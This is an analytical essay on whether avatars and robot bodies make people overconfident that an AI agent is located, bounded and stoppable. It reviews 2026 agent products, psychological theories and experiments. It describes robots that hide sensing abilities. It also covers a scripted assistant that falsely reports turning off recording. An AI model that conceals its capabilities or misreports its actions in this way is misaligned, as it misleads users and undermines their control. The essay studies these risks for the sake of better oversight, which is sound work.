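# Do embodied avatars give people false confidence about controlling an AI system?

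## What a body shows, and where the AI system actually is

Embodiment means giving an AI system a body that people can perceive. The body may be physical, such as a robot or a small device on a desk, or visual, such as a face or a cartoon character on a screen. Designers have built both kinds for decades, largely because people find a machine easier to deal with when they can look at something. The AI model itself usually runs on a company's servers, and it acts through email accounts, web browsers and payment services that have no visible connection to the body. Someone who looks at the body may therefore believe that the whole system is there, that it reaches no further than it seems to, and that it will stop when told. There is only patchy evidence on how many people believe this and whether the body is the cause.

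### Kinds of body

In *Appearance*, a handbook chapter on how artificial agents look, McDonnell and Mutlu (2021) sort bodies by medium. A graphical body is a flat picture or animation. A virtual body is a three-dimensional character that a computer draws, often in real time, on a screen or in a headset. In augmented reality, glasses or a phone make the character appear to stand in the user's own room. Robots have physical bodies, though people sometimes meet them only over video. Some bodies are hybrids, such as the Furhat robot, which has a solid head and a projected, animated face. A dedicated device with a microphone and a small screen for a mascot is probably best counted as a hybrid too.

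An avatar here is a visual character that represents an AI system to its users. In video games, the word usually means the figure that represents the player. Physical presence means that the body is in the room with the person. Social presence is the feeling of being with another social being. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire, and a cartoon face on a phone can produce a good deal of it with no robot in the room.

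Designers pick a body for what people will infer from it. McDonnell and Mutlu write that a familiar figure "jumpstarts" the user's mental model, the working picture a person has of what a thing is and how it behaves. Their examples include a virtual agent that appears as a nurse in scrubs to go over discharge instructions with hospital patients, and a robot butler, which people expect to be good at housework. It seems plausible that people also infer things the designer didn't intend. A nurse or a butler is in one place, sees what is in front of them, and stops when asked.

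Bodies have misled people before. The Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess machine, had a carved figure seated at a wooden chest. Spectators were wrong about what was playing, though the real player, a human operator hidden in the chest, was only a few feet from the figure.

Many studies have examined whether giving an agent a body achieves what designers want. McDonnell and Mutlu cite a review by Deng and colleagues of 65 studies that compared virtual with physical agents. In 78.5% of them, the physical body improved people's perceptions of the agent, their performance on a task, or both; 15.4% found no change and 6.1% found a worse result. Those outcomes concern liking and usefulness, and a person can like a robot more and do better with it while being wrong about where it does its computing.

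### The products of 2026

The question became a practical one in September 2026, when three of the largest AI companies launched assistants with faces within about three weeks.

Meta went first, on September 8, with a personal agent that it describes in *Introducing Muse* (2026). Unlike a chatbot, an agent takes actions. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, explains that a chatbot helps draft an email reply, while an agent could in theory read the incoming message, work out an answer and send it. Users can name their Muse and create an avatar for it, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta followed later that month with the Muse Charm, which Diaz (2026), in *Meta's Muse Charm has everyone captivated with its Tamagotchi style*, compares to the keychain pets of the 1990s. It has a camera, a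 microphone, a wrist strap and a two-inch screen that shows a small avatar.

On September 24, Google introduced a moving face for its Gemini models. Chang and Zheng (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live with Live Avatar*, describe it as a "near real-time visual presence". Google intends it for businesses, mainly for customer support. McNeal (2026) reports in *Google's new Gemini Live Avatars want to make support bots feel more human* that the system can call other software and fetch data in the background while the face keeps talking. For example, it might check a guest into a hotel during the conversation.

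OpenAI followed on September 29 with agents called dots, which OpenAI's *Introducing dots* illustrates with four plush characters. By December 2 they were available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. The journalist Casey Newton tested one early, a pillowy blue cloud named Kicker whose appearance gave no hint of how much it could do. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), its work included drafting an email to a lawyer about a vacation policy and helping to fill in an insurance broker's form by finding the company's lease, researching city websites and checking budget documents.

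The cuteness is deliberate, according to *Cute AI mascots* (2026), a news report. It cites marketing research from 2024 in which babylike looks made users more attached to AI agents and more likely to find them trustworthy. By contrast, Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, said in September that the new Siri was "not designed to be your friend".

Realistic avatars are advancing alongside cartoon ones. *Nearly half of test subjects mistook Tavus' AI video avatar* (gen-ai.news, October 1, 2026) reported on Griffin, a video avatar from the company Tavus. In Tavus's own study, 48% of participants thought after a one-minute call that they had spoken with a real person, against about 2% for earlier systems. Tavus has a commercial interest in this result, which measures only whether participants mistook the avatar for a human. It does not show what they would have believed about the system's reach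 or about stopping it.

### Where the parts of a system sit

A mascot like these represents a system with several components in different places, and one request can pass through most of them. Suppose someone asks Muse to get a bill lowered, a job Meta advertises. The app on the phone does little more than send the request and show the reply. The agent runs in a data centre on a virtual machine, a computer that exists as software, which Meta reserves for that user and equips with its own browser. The agent relies on a model, Muse Spark, for each step. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training has fixed and that determine its output. Commercial providers normally keep the weights on their own servers, where the same weights serve many customers at once.

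The system also includes accounts and tools. The agent opens the utility's website, fills out forms, negotiates, and can pay any money due with a one-time card number. The logins for these services and the user's data are in secure cloud storage. Muse also stores what the user has told it, including details mentioned only once. A second program, the Sentinel, runs on the same machine and has to approve anything that goes out to the internet. Muse's safety depends a good deal on the Sentinel, which the avatar doesn't show.

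The last component is the people at the provider. Meta plans a version of Muse later in 2026 in which only the user holds the encryption key, "so not even Meta can access it". This suggests that Meta could access the data in the ordinary version, whatever its rules on access. Staff for some other systems read samples of conversations to improve the model, or take over a robot by remote control when it gets stuck.

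These agents don't need the user's phone to stay on. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company's earlier agents for teams run in the cloud "so they can keep working even when you're not", and Google's *Gemini Drops* promotes the agent Gemini Spark as one that gets things done "even if you close your laptop". Dots have their own cloud computers, can work around the clock and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese launch page. The plush character is only one way to reach a dot, since users can also reach the same one through ChatGPT, text messages, Slack, Teams or a voice call. Users may still be mistaken about where their agents run, but the companies openly advertise these features as a convenience.

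Some AI systems are where they appear to be. Meta also makes Muse Glimmer, a model of 30 billion parameters (another word for weights) that anyone can download, and Intel promotes it for always-on agents that run on the user's own hardware. At four bits per parameter, the weights take up about 15 gigabytes, which a well-equipped laptop can hold. If such a model drives a desk robot from a computer inside the robot, with no network connection, the body accurately shows where the system is and what it can affect. The system can sense and move only what the robot can, and it stops when the power is cut. If the robot also had a network connection and an email password, the system would still be running inside it but could act far beyond the reach of its arms.

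### Three beliefs, and what would make them false

It helps to distinguish the beliefs that a system is *located* (it is in one place), *bounded* (it senses and acts no further than its visible body) and *controllable* (it does what it is told and someone can stop it). With a kettle there is no need to separate them, because it is in the kitchen, heats only the water inside it and turns off at the switch.

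Muse, Meta's AI agent, is neither located in the phone nor limited to it, yet Meta gives users a fair amount of control over it. The agent asks before it sends an email or buys something, shows a record of what it has done and plans to do, and lets users disconnect a service whenever they like. Similarly, most people manage an online bank account well enough, though hardly anyone knows where it "is". So a study showing that users are wrong about where an agent runs does not establish that they are wrong about whether they can stop it.

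*Perceived control* is how much influence a person says they have over a system, while *actual control* is what they can in fact make it do, prevent it from doing or stop. Psychologists also measure the *sense of agency*, the feeling of having caused an outcome by one's own action. If a user says "stop" and the mascot freezes and looks up, the user rightly feels that they caused this, and may well tell a researcher afterwards that they have the agent under control. Actual control depends on whether the browser in the data centre also stopped, which the user cannot tell from that feeling.

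False confidence means believing more strongly than the facts warrant that a system is located, bounded or controllable. To show that a body produces it, a researcher needs to measure the belief, establish the facts, find a gap between them, and then show that the gap shrinks when the body is absent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 out of 100 people who use an agent with a mascot wrongly think that closing the app ends its current job. If 60 out of 100 people who use the same agent through plain text think so too, the mascot did not cause the mistake, which comes from how people understand apps. If only 35 of the plain-text users think so, the mascot appears to account for the other 25. If 80 do, the mascot helps people avoid the mistake.

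False confidence differs from overtrust, which is relying on a system more than its reliability justifies. For example, someone can know that an agent runs in a data centre and still rely on its incorrect tax advice.

### A home robot and four ways to stop it

Suppose a household owns a robot with cameras behind its eyes, microphones, a battery and a charging cable. A small onboard program keeps it upright and listens for its name. Everything else comes from a model on the manufacturer's servers. An agent there keeps a memory of the household and has access to the family's email, a grocery account and the smart lock on the front door. The agent works on long jobs even when the robot isn't moving.

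| What the owner does | What this stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the robot's eyes | The picture, if the lids cover the lenses; otherwise only the look of watching | Microphones, motors, the remote agent and all its accounts |
| Switches the robot off | Movement, cameras and microphones, provided that "off" is not a standby mode | The remote agent, its current jobs, its accounts, its memory, and any access that staff have to these |
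| Unplugs the robot | Charging, and nothing else until the battery runs down | At first everything; once the battery is flat, the same as after switching off |
| Revokes the agent's access to the accounts | New emails, new grocery orders, new commands to the lock | The robot's cameras, microphones and motors; the remote agent; its memory, including what it has already read |

A robot that closes its eyelids while its camera keeps recording is the clearest example of a misleading cue. Writers on robots and privacy call it dishonest anthropomorphism when a humanlike feature misleads people about what a machine does, and this would qualify. The power button is harder to judge because it does stop the robot from seeing, hearing or moving. An owner who is worried only about the camera in the bedroom is right to rely on it. But if the owner presses it because the agent has started sending strange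 emails, it switches off the robot and not the agent, which could still unlock the front door.

Revoking access deals with the door and the emails, but it cannot recall a message or cancel an order that has already gone through. Even after all four steps, an agent could keep comparing prices on public websites, because that requires neither the robot nor the family's accounts. To stop that work, the owner has to pause or delete the agent itself. Real products offer such controls. For example, users can pause a dot at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. But that control is in software, so the provider's servers have to carry it out, and the owner has to know to look for it there rather than on the robot.

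## Theories that predict more confidence, and theories that predict less

Whether owners look for the pause control on the robot or in an app depends partly on what they think the robot is. Psychologists, roboticists and philosophers have several theories relevant to this. Most are older than today's AI agents and weren't developed for a mascot whose model runs in a data centre. Using them to make a prediction about such a mascot therefore requires an extra premise or two, and those premises are usually the weak part of the argument.

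### Responding to the machine in front of you

Source orientation refers to whom or what people think they are dealing with, whether the device, the program, the company or a person behind it. People often apply social rules to computers, and Sundar and Nass (2000) tested two explanations for this in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*. One is that people respond to the computer itself as an independent party. The other is that they have an unseen programmer in mind and treat the computer as a means of communicating with that person.

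In Sundar and Nass's first study, every participant had the same interaction with a computer, but the researchers told some that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with the people who had written the software. The two groups responded differently, whereas they should have responded alike if users always think of a programmer. In a second study, a hypothetical "networker" took the programmer's place, and the groups differed again. The researchers concluded that people respond to the computer as a source in its own right.

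Applying this to a mascot also requires assuming that a character with a face gives people a more definite partner to respond to than a text box does, and that people who attend to the character think less about the company, the servers and the accounts. If both are true, a mascot should strengthen the belief that a system has a definite location and boundaries. This argument doesn't predict whether users expect the system to stop when told.

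Neither premise comes from the experiments. Sundar and Nass varied what people believed about the source, not what it looked like, and if a plain computer already holds people's whole attention, a face can add little. Responding to a machine is also different from having a view about where it is. Someone can thank a cash machine while knowing that the bank keeps the record of their balance elsewhere. Andrea Guzman's interviews with users of voice assistants, discussed later, are more direct evidence on this point.

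### Wanting to understand the system

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes three factors to explain why people anthropomorphise in some situations and not in others. The first is their knowledge of humans, which they draw on when something brings it to mind and it seems to apply. The second is their desire to explain and predict what other agents do, called effectance motivation. The third is their desire for company.

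A face affects people mainly by bringing to mind what they know about humans. Eyes or a voice can be enough, according to Chicago Booth's article about this research, *Are you looking at me*. The article also describes brain imaging in which thinking about objects activated the regions people use to infer what others are thinking.

The wish to predict matters more for questions of control. An agent that works out of sight for hours is hard to predict, but someone who pictures it as a small, eager assistant has an easy way to guess what it will do next and will probably feel less lost. So a face should make people more confident about how the system will behave, especially when the system is confusing.

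Whether that confidence is false depends on how accurate it is to picture the system as a human assistant. The picture is quite accurate for much of what Meta's Muse does. For example, Muse asks before it spends money, as a sensible human assistant would. The picture is inaccurate where the system does things no human could, such as working around the clock.

The theory of Epley and colleagues explains when people anthropomorphise, though, and not how confident they feel afterwards. People can want to predict a system without feeling able to. The theory is also awkward to test with a survey, because being baffled by a system may lead people to see a person in it. If so, a survey could find that those who anthropomorphise most feel least in control, even if anthropomorphising had made each of them feel somewhat more in control. To find out whether a face makes people feel more in control,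 researchers have to assign it at random.

### Illusions of control

The psychologist Ellen Langer argued in 1975 that people can feel in control of an outcome that is pure chance if the situation resembles one that takes skill. Clark and Wohl (2021) list the four features that Langer thought could cause this confusion: choice, involvement, competition and familiarity.

In one of Langer's original experiments, an experimenter sold lottery tickets to people at work, letting some choose a ticket and handing one to others. *The Deployment of Personal Luck*, a later psychology paper on luck, reports that the people who chose their ticket later asked nearly 4.5 times as much to resell it as those who were handed one. In another of the experiments, which Clark and Wohl describe, some participants received a ticket in parts over successive days, while others received it all at once. On the day of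 the draw, everyone could swap their ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who had received their ticket in parts, 64% kept it, compared with 32% of the others.

These features are easy to find in an AI mascot. Naming Muse and creating its avatar take choice and involvement. A character dressed as a nurse or a butler is familiar. Giving instructions to a character also feels rather like managing a person, which takes skill. If Langer was right, such features should raise perceived control even when actual control doesn't change.

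But the illusion has not held up well. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes a 1995 article by Kühberger and colleagues, who failed in all four of their experiments to replicate Langer's findings and a related result. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) posed a larger challenge with 17 preregistered experiments involving 10,825 participants. In one, people either picked three numbers from one to six or received three at random, and won if a number drawn by the computer was among them. On a nine-point scale, the choosers rated their chance of winning at 5.49 and the others at 5.45. In another, people could bet up to 50 cents on a single number, and both groups bet 21 cents on average. Choice also made no difference when the odds were unclear, which is closer to the position of someone using an AI agent.

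Klusowski and colleagues also explain how Langer could have got the original results without any illusion of control. People who choose a ticket may like it more, or expect to regret giving it away if it wins. Some people also already hold a mistaken belief, for example that the middle ticket is lucky. Being able to choose doesn't cause this belief but does reveal it, because they take the middle ticket and say it will probably win. Most of those who can't choose get a different ticket and don't say this about it.

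All of this also applies to mascots. An owner who won't exchange a plush character for a safer product may be fond of the character without overestimating their control over it. And if people who already trust AI agents are more likely to give them faces, comparing users who chose a face with users who didn't would make it look as if the face caused the trust.

There is now little reason to expect that choosing an avatar's colour or hairstyle makes people overestimate their control. Familiarity and involvement are still possible causes, because Klusowski and colleagues tested only choice. A lottery is also a much simpler case than an agent. Nobody can influence a fair draw, so any feeling of control over it is an error. But an agent often does what its user asks, so the feeling would be an illusion only to the extent that it exceeds the user's actual control.

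### Another will in the room

A body could also make people feel less in control. Like the theory of Epley and colleagues, this argument starts from the premise that people treat something as an agent if it has a face or moves by itself. In *When robots appear to have a mind*, van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019) expect psychological theories about how people understand one another to apply to robots, because most robots either move in ways that are hard to predict or look like someone to socialise with. People also expect an agent to have aims of its own, and so to be capable of refusing a request, as a colleague might. On this reasoning, users will feel that they share control with the system, or even compete with it for control, and will feel less responsible for what happens. Experiments on the sense of agency, covered in a later section, test this fairly directly.

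Kim and McGill (2011), in *Gaming with Mr. Slot or Gaming the Slot Machine*, argue that people who see a mind in an object expect from it whatever they expect from other humans. Their theory allows for both more and less confidence, because someone who feels powerful expects to get their way with the machine, while someone who feels powerless expects to be at its mercy. Looser anthropomorphism, such as calling a brand trustworthy, is only an analogy and doesn't necessarily have this effect.

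In one experiment, 61 students first wrote about a time when they had power over other people or when someone had power over them. They then looked at a picture of a slot machine. In one version, three red bars at the top formed two eyes and a mouth, while in the other the bars formed a single strip. Students who had recalled being powerful were more willing to play the machine with the face than the one without (4.13 against 2.27 on a seven-point scale). Students who had recalled being powerless were less willing to play the one with the face (2.71 against 3.71).

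Willingness to gamble is only a rough sign of perceived control, so the second experiment asked 84 students directly how much control they felt, this time over skin cancer instead of a slot machine. Some read a health message that described skin cancers as a crime family who attack people, and the others read much the same facts in ordinary language. Students primed to feel powerful reported more control if they had read the crime-family version (4.56) than if they had read the plain one (3.71), while students primed to feel powerless reported less (3.75 against 4.37).

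These two experiments are thin evidence for a theory about AI mascots. The groups averaged about 15 people in the first experiment and 21 in the second, and several comparisons of perceived risk fell short of the usual threshold for significance. When the slot machine had no face, the powerless students were keener to play than the powerful ones, a result Kim and McGill had not predicted and explained only afterwards. Neither experiment involved a body that moved or talked.

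Still, the idea affects how to read other studies. If a face raises perceived control in half of users and lowers it equally in the other half, the average doesn't change, and a researcher who looks only at the average will conclude that faces have no effect. The people to worry about might be confident managers rather than nervous beginners who already suspect that the system has its own plans.

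People who feel less in control of a system can still make the other two mistakes. A person could find a desk robot as stubborn as a cat and still believe that, like a cat, it is all in one place and can't read their email. The theories therefore conflict only over whether a body makes a system seem controllable. They probably all predict that a body makes it seem located and bounded, because the agents people know best are humans and animals, which have one body each.

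### Cues that mislead

The explanations so far attribute the mistake mainly to the user's own habits of thought. *Averting Robot Eyes* (Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues, 2017), written by legal scholars and roboticists, focuses more on designs that take advantage of those habits. It predicts that home robots will cause three kinds of privacy problem, involving data, boundaries and social relationships, and proposes five design principles, including honest anthropomorphism.

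Boundaries here are the ones people set by working out who can see or hear them. *Block that metaphor* (Grossman, 2018), an account of this work, gives the examples of heat sensors that can see through walls and robot eyes that watch people while appearing to look elsewhere. In both cases, people fail to protect themselves because they don't know they need to.

Rueben and Smart (2016), two members of the group, had earlier separated honesty from transparency. They call a robot transparent if what it expresses matches what is going on inside it, and honest if it doesn't try to deceive people by speech, action or appearance. A mascot could be one without the other. Suppose a designer makes a character doze off when nobody has spoken to it for a while, just because it looks sweet, while the agent behind it keeps filling in forms. Nobody has tried to deceive the user, but the sleeping face wrongly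 suggests that the system is idle.

Leong and Selinger (2019), in *Robot Eyes Wide Shut*, developed the principle into a taxonomy of dishonest anthropomorphism and its harms. They argue that humanlike features trigger quick, automatic thinking, which comes with expectations about what the other party can do. A robot can break those expectations if it has abilities no human has, such as seeing in infrared. They want robots to signal clearly what they are doing and how they differ from people.

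If people read a home robot's eyes much as they read a person's, and its sensors and network connections don't depend on where the eyes point, then people would be expected to guard against what the face appears to notice and neglect the rest. This prediction concerns the belief that a system is bounded, and it is more specific than any that follows from source orientation. But both works are about what a designer could exploit, and neither establishes how many people such cues mislead or for how long.

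Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel argue that people respond emotionally to humanlike cues without first forming a view about what is inside the machine, so the reaction to a face doesn't require a false belief. If they are right, someone might relax when a robot shuts its eyes and still say, if asked, that the camera could be running. Researchers would need to look at what people do as well as what they say, because a person who undresses in front of a robot with closed eyes has lost some privacy whatever they say on a questionnaire.

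More recent work tends to focus on whether a machine passes itself off as a person. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) sorts systems into four levels. At level 0, a system claims no human qualities. At level 1, it has humanlike features but reminds users that it is a machine. At level 2, it also implies that it has aims of its own, and at level 3 it claims feelings or a lasting self. The paper recommends level 1 for most applications.

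That would be a sensible rule against false friends, but it does little about hidden reach. Their examples of level 0, which they sum up as "you get what you see", include robot vacuum cleaners. A vacuum cleaner could belong at that level and still send a map of the house to its manufacturer. A desk robot could tell its owner every morning that it is only a machine, and the owner might conclude that the machine on the desk is the whole system.

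### Is hiding an ability worse than faking one?

The philosopher John Danaher thinks that people have run these different complaints together. According to Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that breaks the expectations people normally attach to it, and this serves some further purpose of the robot or of someone else. Danaher then sorts robot deception by what the signal is about:

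- *External state deception* is about the outside world. A medical robot might mislead patients about their health so that they buy treatment they don't need.
- *Superficial state deception* suggests an ability or inner state that the robot lacks, as when a robot that feels nothing acts affectionately.
- *Hidden state deception* conceals an ability or state that the robot has. Danaher's example is the robot from *Averting Robot Eyes* that only seems to look away.

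Hidden state deception matters most for false confidence because it makes a system seem more limited than it is. The owner thinks, for example, that the microphone is off or that the robot can't open the front door. Someone who overestimates a robot's affection may get hurt, but an owner who makes these mistakes won't take precautions and usually gets no sign that any were needed.

Danaher ranks it as the worst kind for a different reason, which draws on the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as buying something in a shop, and thick ones, such as friendship and family. Thick relations rest on shared history and a sense of belonging, and they carry duties of loyalty, while thin relations carry few duties. Betrayal gives a person reason to rethink what a thick relation meant. Danaher argues that some robots enter thick relations, because companies market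 them as companions and because owners build up a history with them. If such a robot secretly works against its owner, it betrays them, and an appeal to a greater good can't excuse this as easily as it could between strangers.

The argument also needs the controversial premise that a friendship with a robot can be real, since otherwise the robot has no friendship to betray. Danaher therefore defends "ethical behaviourism", the view that consistent behaviour is the best evidence anyone has about another's inner states, so an owner is entitled to treat a robot's consistent affection as genuine. On this view, most superficial state deception isn't deception. Danaher accepts the irony that hidden cameras count as betrayal only if the robot's affection counts as genuine.

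Danaher answers two objections. Margalit suggests at one point that only humans can have thick relations, and Danaher replies that this assumes ethical behaviourism is false. Others might point to experiments in which people judge robots more by results than by duties. Danaher answers that those experiments involved trolley-style dilemmas rather than companions, and that they measured what people expect of robots, not what people should expect.

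Even if both replies succeed, the argument covers only some of the cases that matter here. Danaher leaves out robots that stay in thin relations, such as a robot barista or a self-driving car. The avatar that checks a guest into a hotel surely belongs with them. If it kept listening after its face disappeared from the screen, the guest would be as mistaken about it as the owner of a companion robot, and could lose as much. Danaher mentions another basis for a duty of loyalty, the one that applies to lawyers and trustees, but notes that the law would have to extend it well beyond its present range.

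A simpler argument supports the same ranking without any claim about friendship. It may be impossible to settle whether a robot's affection is genuine, but an engineer can check whether its camera is recording. A user who knew the camera was recording could cover the lens or leave the room, and hiding the recording takes that choice away. This applies to both the hotel avatar and the companion.

The ranking has limits, however. Schultz, Scorici and Seele (2022) argue that companies which present robots as humanlike exploit their superior knowledge and let observers believe in unrealistic abilities. Obedience is one such ability. If a mascot freezes at the word "stop" while its job continues elsewhere, the gesture both fakes obedience and hides the ongoing work. Danaher could fairly reply that this is also wrong on a behaviourist view, because the gesture is inconsistent with what the system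 does afterwards. But the owner sees only the gesture, so when people judge whether they can control a system, a fake ability can be as dangerous as a hidden one.

Danaher's definition also requires the deception to serve some further purpose, which false confidence doesn't require. A user who thinks Muse has stopped because the little character has vanished from the screen is mistaken, but Meta is open about this and nobody has deceived or betrayed the user.

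### The rival predictions

The table applies each theory to a face on a screen, a body that moves, and a robot in the room. Most entries are extrapolations, since the original works rarely separate these cases. The tests assume that everyone uses the same agent and has the same actual control over it.

| Theory | A face | A moving body | A physical robot | Measurement that would refute the prediction |
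|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source orientation | Users think about the character and less about the company | The same, more strongly | Users believe the whole system is in the robot | Asked where their request went, users with a body name remote servers as often as users of plain text |
| Three-factor theory | Users feel able to predict the system | More so, especially if the movement is puzzling | Most of all, if it looks humanlike | Users with a body are no more confident when they forecast the agent's next action |
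| Illusion of control | More perceived control if the face is familiar or users helped make it | More if users guide the movement | More with handling and practice | Ratings of one's own influence stay the same whatever the familiarity or involvement |
| Another will | Less perceived control | Less still, if it moves unprompted | Least | Perceived control is as high with a body as without one |
| Social power (Kim and McGill) | More perceived control for users who feel powerful, less for those who feel powerless | The same, if users see a mind in it | The same, if users see a mind in it | The body shifts both groups in the same direction |
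| Dishonest anthropomorphism | Users think closed eyes mean that nothing is watching | Users guard only against what it turns towards | Users feel unobserved once they leave the room | Users hide as much from a robot with closed eyes as from one with open eyes |

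## Experiments on where people think an agent is and what it can perceive

The 2018 experiment in *Does a Digital Assistant Need a Body?* comes closest to directly testing whether a body makes a system seem to have a location and limits. Kim, Boelling and colleagues gave 15 people three versions of a digital assistant and asked, among other things, whether it could still see and hear them after it had agreed to leave them alone.

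### An assistant that walks out of the room

The participants, aged 23 to 66, came from a university community. Each sat in a small room wearing an augmented-reality headset and used all three versions of the agent in turn. One was only a voice. Another had a woman's body that stood in one spot and tapped on a virtual tablet to carry out requests. The third had the same body but could walk, so it crossed the room to switch on a lamp and left through an open door to do jobs elsewhere in the lab.

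This was a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden human operates a system that participants believe is automatic. The operator sat behind the back wall, followed the participant over live video and audio, and triggered recorded phrases and animations. The lamp actually turned on, but the other tasks were simulated. When a participant told the assistant to shut the lab's main door or check the temperature, it only gave a scripted answer.

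At the end of each session, the participant asked for some privacy. The assistant always agreed and told the participant to shout its name if they needed it. The voice then went quiet, the stationary character put on headphones and closed its eyes, and the walking character left through the door. Participants rated how confident they were that the assistant could no longer hear or see them, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very). The operator's video and audio were the same in every case.

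| Average rating | Voice only | Stationary body | Walking body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the assistant could no longer hear or see the participant | 2.67 | 3.27 | 5.07 |
| Confidence that it could see, hear and feel what was going on in the lab | 4.27 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Confidence that it could carry out requests, such as closing the door | 3.47 | 3.73 | 4.58 |
| Social presence | 3.62 | 4.50 | 5.38 |

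The walking character scored significantly higher than the stationary character and the voice on all four measures. The stationary character scored higher than the voice only on social presence, the feeling of being in someone's company. Compared with the voice, it didn't measurably change what people thought the assistant could sense or do.

The privacy ratings are good evidence of false confidence. They were 2.4 points higher for the walking character than for the voice, even though the facts about the system were the same in all three sessions. The average ratings for the voice and the stationary character were below the midpoint of 4, so people were rightly doubtful in those sessions. The walking character's exit, rather than its body, apparently persuaded people that they had privacy. This fits the general idea behind dishonest anthropomorphism but gives little support to the specific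 prediction that closed eyes are enough to reassure people.

The stationary body gave some people a new reason for doubt. Many complained about the tablet because they couldn't tell whether the character was doing what they had asked or something else.

### Doubts about the privacy result

Kim and colleagues tested only fifteen people, after pilot tests suggested that the effects would be large. That was enough to detect a difference of about two points, but probably too few to detect the 0.6-point difference between the voice and the stationary character, so a motionless body may have some effect that the study missed.

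Each participant also saw every version. Someone who had just watched one assistant leave the room had an obvious reason to rate the next one lower for staying, and may have guessed what the researchers were comparing. The owner of a home robot usually has nothing to compare it with. Showing each participant only one version would have avoided this problem but required many more people.

People may also have rated the walking character highly on everything because they liked it, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It was also rated highest for reliability and helpfulness, and a high rating was the favourable answer to every confidence question. However, the gap between the walking character and the voice was about twice as large for privacy as for the other two confidence questions.

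A more serious problem is that participants rated whether "the assistant" could hear and see them, and some may have taken this to mean only the character. A person can be sure that a cartoon woman in the corridor isn't watching and still suspect that the researchers are. Participants had reason to suspect this because they had earlier asked the assistant to turn off the lab's video and audio recording. A researcher could test for this suspicion by asking whether anyone or anything was still listening, or by seeing whether people were willing to take a private phone call.

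Kim and colleagues predicted that a body would make people more confident about privacy, and they describe the added confidence as a positive effect. They call the result fascinating, given that the technology capturing the participants was the same throughout, and recommend further research. Calling it positive would be reasonable for a product whose microphones and cameras switched off when the character left, but for the system they built, the extra confidence was a mistake.

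### What people thought the assistant had done

The request to stop recording concerns control as well as sensing. The assistant replied, "Done. I turned off the recording system," but this reply was scripted and switched nothing off. A participant who believed it would have been falsely confident that their order had stopped the recording.

It isn't clear how many people believed it, because Kim and colleagues report only the average of this question and three others, about closing the door and passing on two messages. The average was 4.58 for the walking character and 3.47 for the voice, so the walking character made people more confident that the assistant had done things it hadn't done.

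Kim and colleagues think a body matters here because participants couldn't check the outcome. They doubt it would have mattered for a task like turning on the lamp, where people can see whether it comes on. If they are right, the risk is greatest for agents such as Muse and dots, which do much of their work out of the user's sight.

The questions about seeing, hearing and feeling the lab directly measure what people thought the assistant could sense. People were most confident that the walking character could perceive the lab when they sent it to look around, and also most confident that it could no longer perceive them after it had left. Both answers make sense if they thought its senses travelled with its body, as a person's do. But people also credited the assistant with senses when it was only a voice, which scored 4.27.

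These questions covered only human senses, so the answers don't show whether people thought the assistant could store what it heard or sense things that humans can't. Someone could correctly believe that an assistant hears the room without knowing that it keeps the audio.

### The same robot with a different explanation

Kim and colleagues kept the system the same and changed the body. In *When Humanoid Robots Become Human-Like Interaction Partners*, Stenzel, Chinellato and colleagues (2012) instead kept a robot's body the same and changed what people believed about the system behind it.

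They used a variant of the Simon task, a standard test of reaction times. In the basic version, a person presses a left key when a square appears on a screen and a right key when a diamond appears. The shape can appear on either side of the screen. Its position is irrelevant, yet people respond faster when it is on the same side as the correct key. This effect normally disappears if the person has only one key and responds to only one of the shapes, but it returns when someone sits next to them and responds to the other shape. A common explanation is that people automatically track a partner's actions as if these were the other half of their own task.

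In this experiment the partner was a robot, a humanoid torso with cameras for eyes that pressed its key with one finger. *How deeply do we include robotic agents in the self?* (Stenzel, Chinellato and colleagues, 2013), a later analysis of the same data, describes the set-up. Each of 48 students at a Spanish university did 512 trials beside the robot, which made occasional errors, as a human partner would. The researchers told some students that the robot worked much as a person does, with a neural network in its body that made decisions based on its camera images. They told the others that a computer outside the robot was sending it a fixed series of signals.

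The finger moved the same way for everyone, but the effect appeared only among students who thought the robot made its own decisions. Both stories were false, because an experimenter behind a panel triggered each movement by pressing a button. So a short explanation can stop people from reacting to a moving robot beside them as a partner. This gives some hope that telling users how a system works could correct false confidence.

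Researchers disagree about which part of the explanation mattered. The original interpretation was that people keep track of a robot's actions when they think it has humanlike thought processes. In *The joint Simon effect depends on perceived agency, but not intentionality* (2014), Stenzel, Dolk and colleagues put more weight on the location of the cause. Students who heard about the outside computer could still see the finger press the key, but they had learned that the cause was somewhere else.

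The 2014 paper supports this with two experiments on human partners, each with 32 participants. When the partner pressed the key normally, participants were 16 milliseconds faster if the shape was on their own side. When a computer pulled the key down under the partner's finger, the difference was only 3 milliseconds and not significant. In the other experiment, the partner wore a cap with electrodes, and the researchers told half the participants that she was operating the key with her brain signals. These participants mostly accepted that she was acting on purpose, but the effect didn't appear. Seeing a body cause the result seems to matter more than knowing who is in charge. If this applies to AI agents, which is far from certain, people would react strongly when an agent used a robot to press a button in front of them and hardly at all when it paid a bill online, even if they knew the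 same agent was doing both.

Some evidence goes against the emphasis on location. People tend to look where a face is looking, and *I See What You Mean* (2012) found that the same robot face directed people's attention more strongly when they believed a human was controlling it. That human would also be outside the robot, so outside control doesn't in itself weaken the response to a body. The response seems to depend on whether people think a mind is controlling the face, wherever that mind is.

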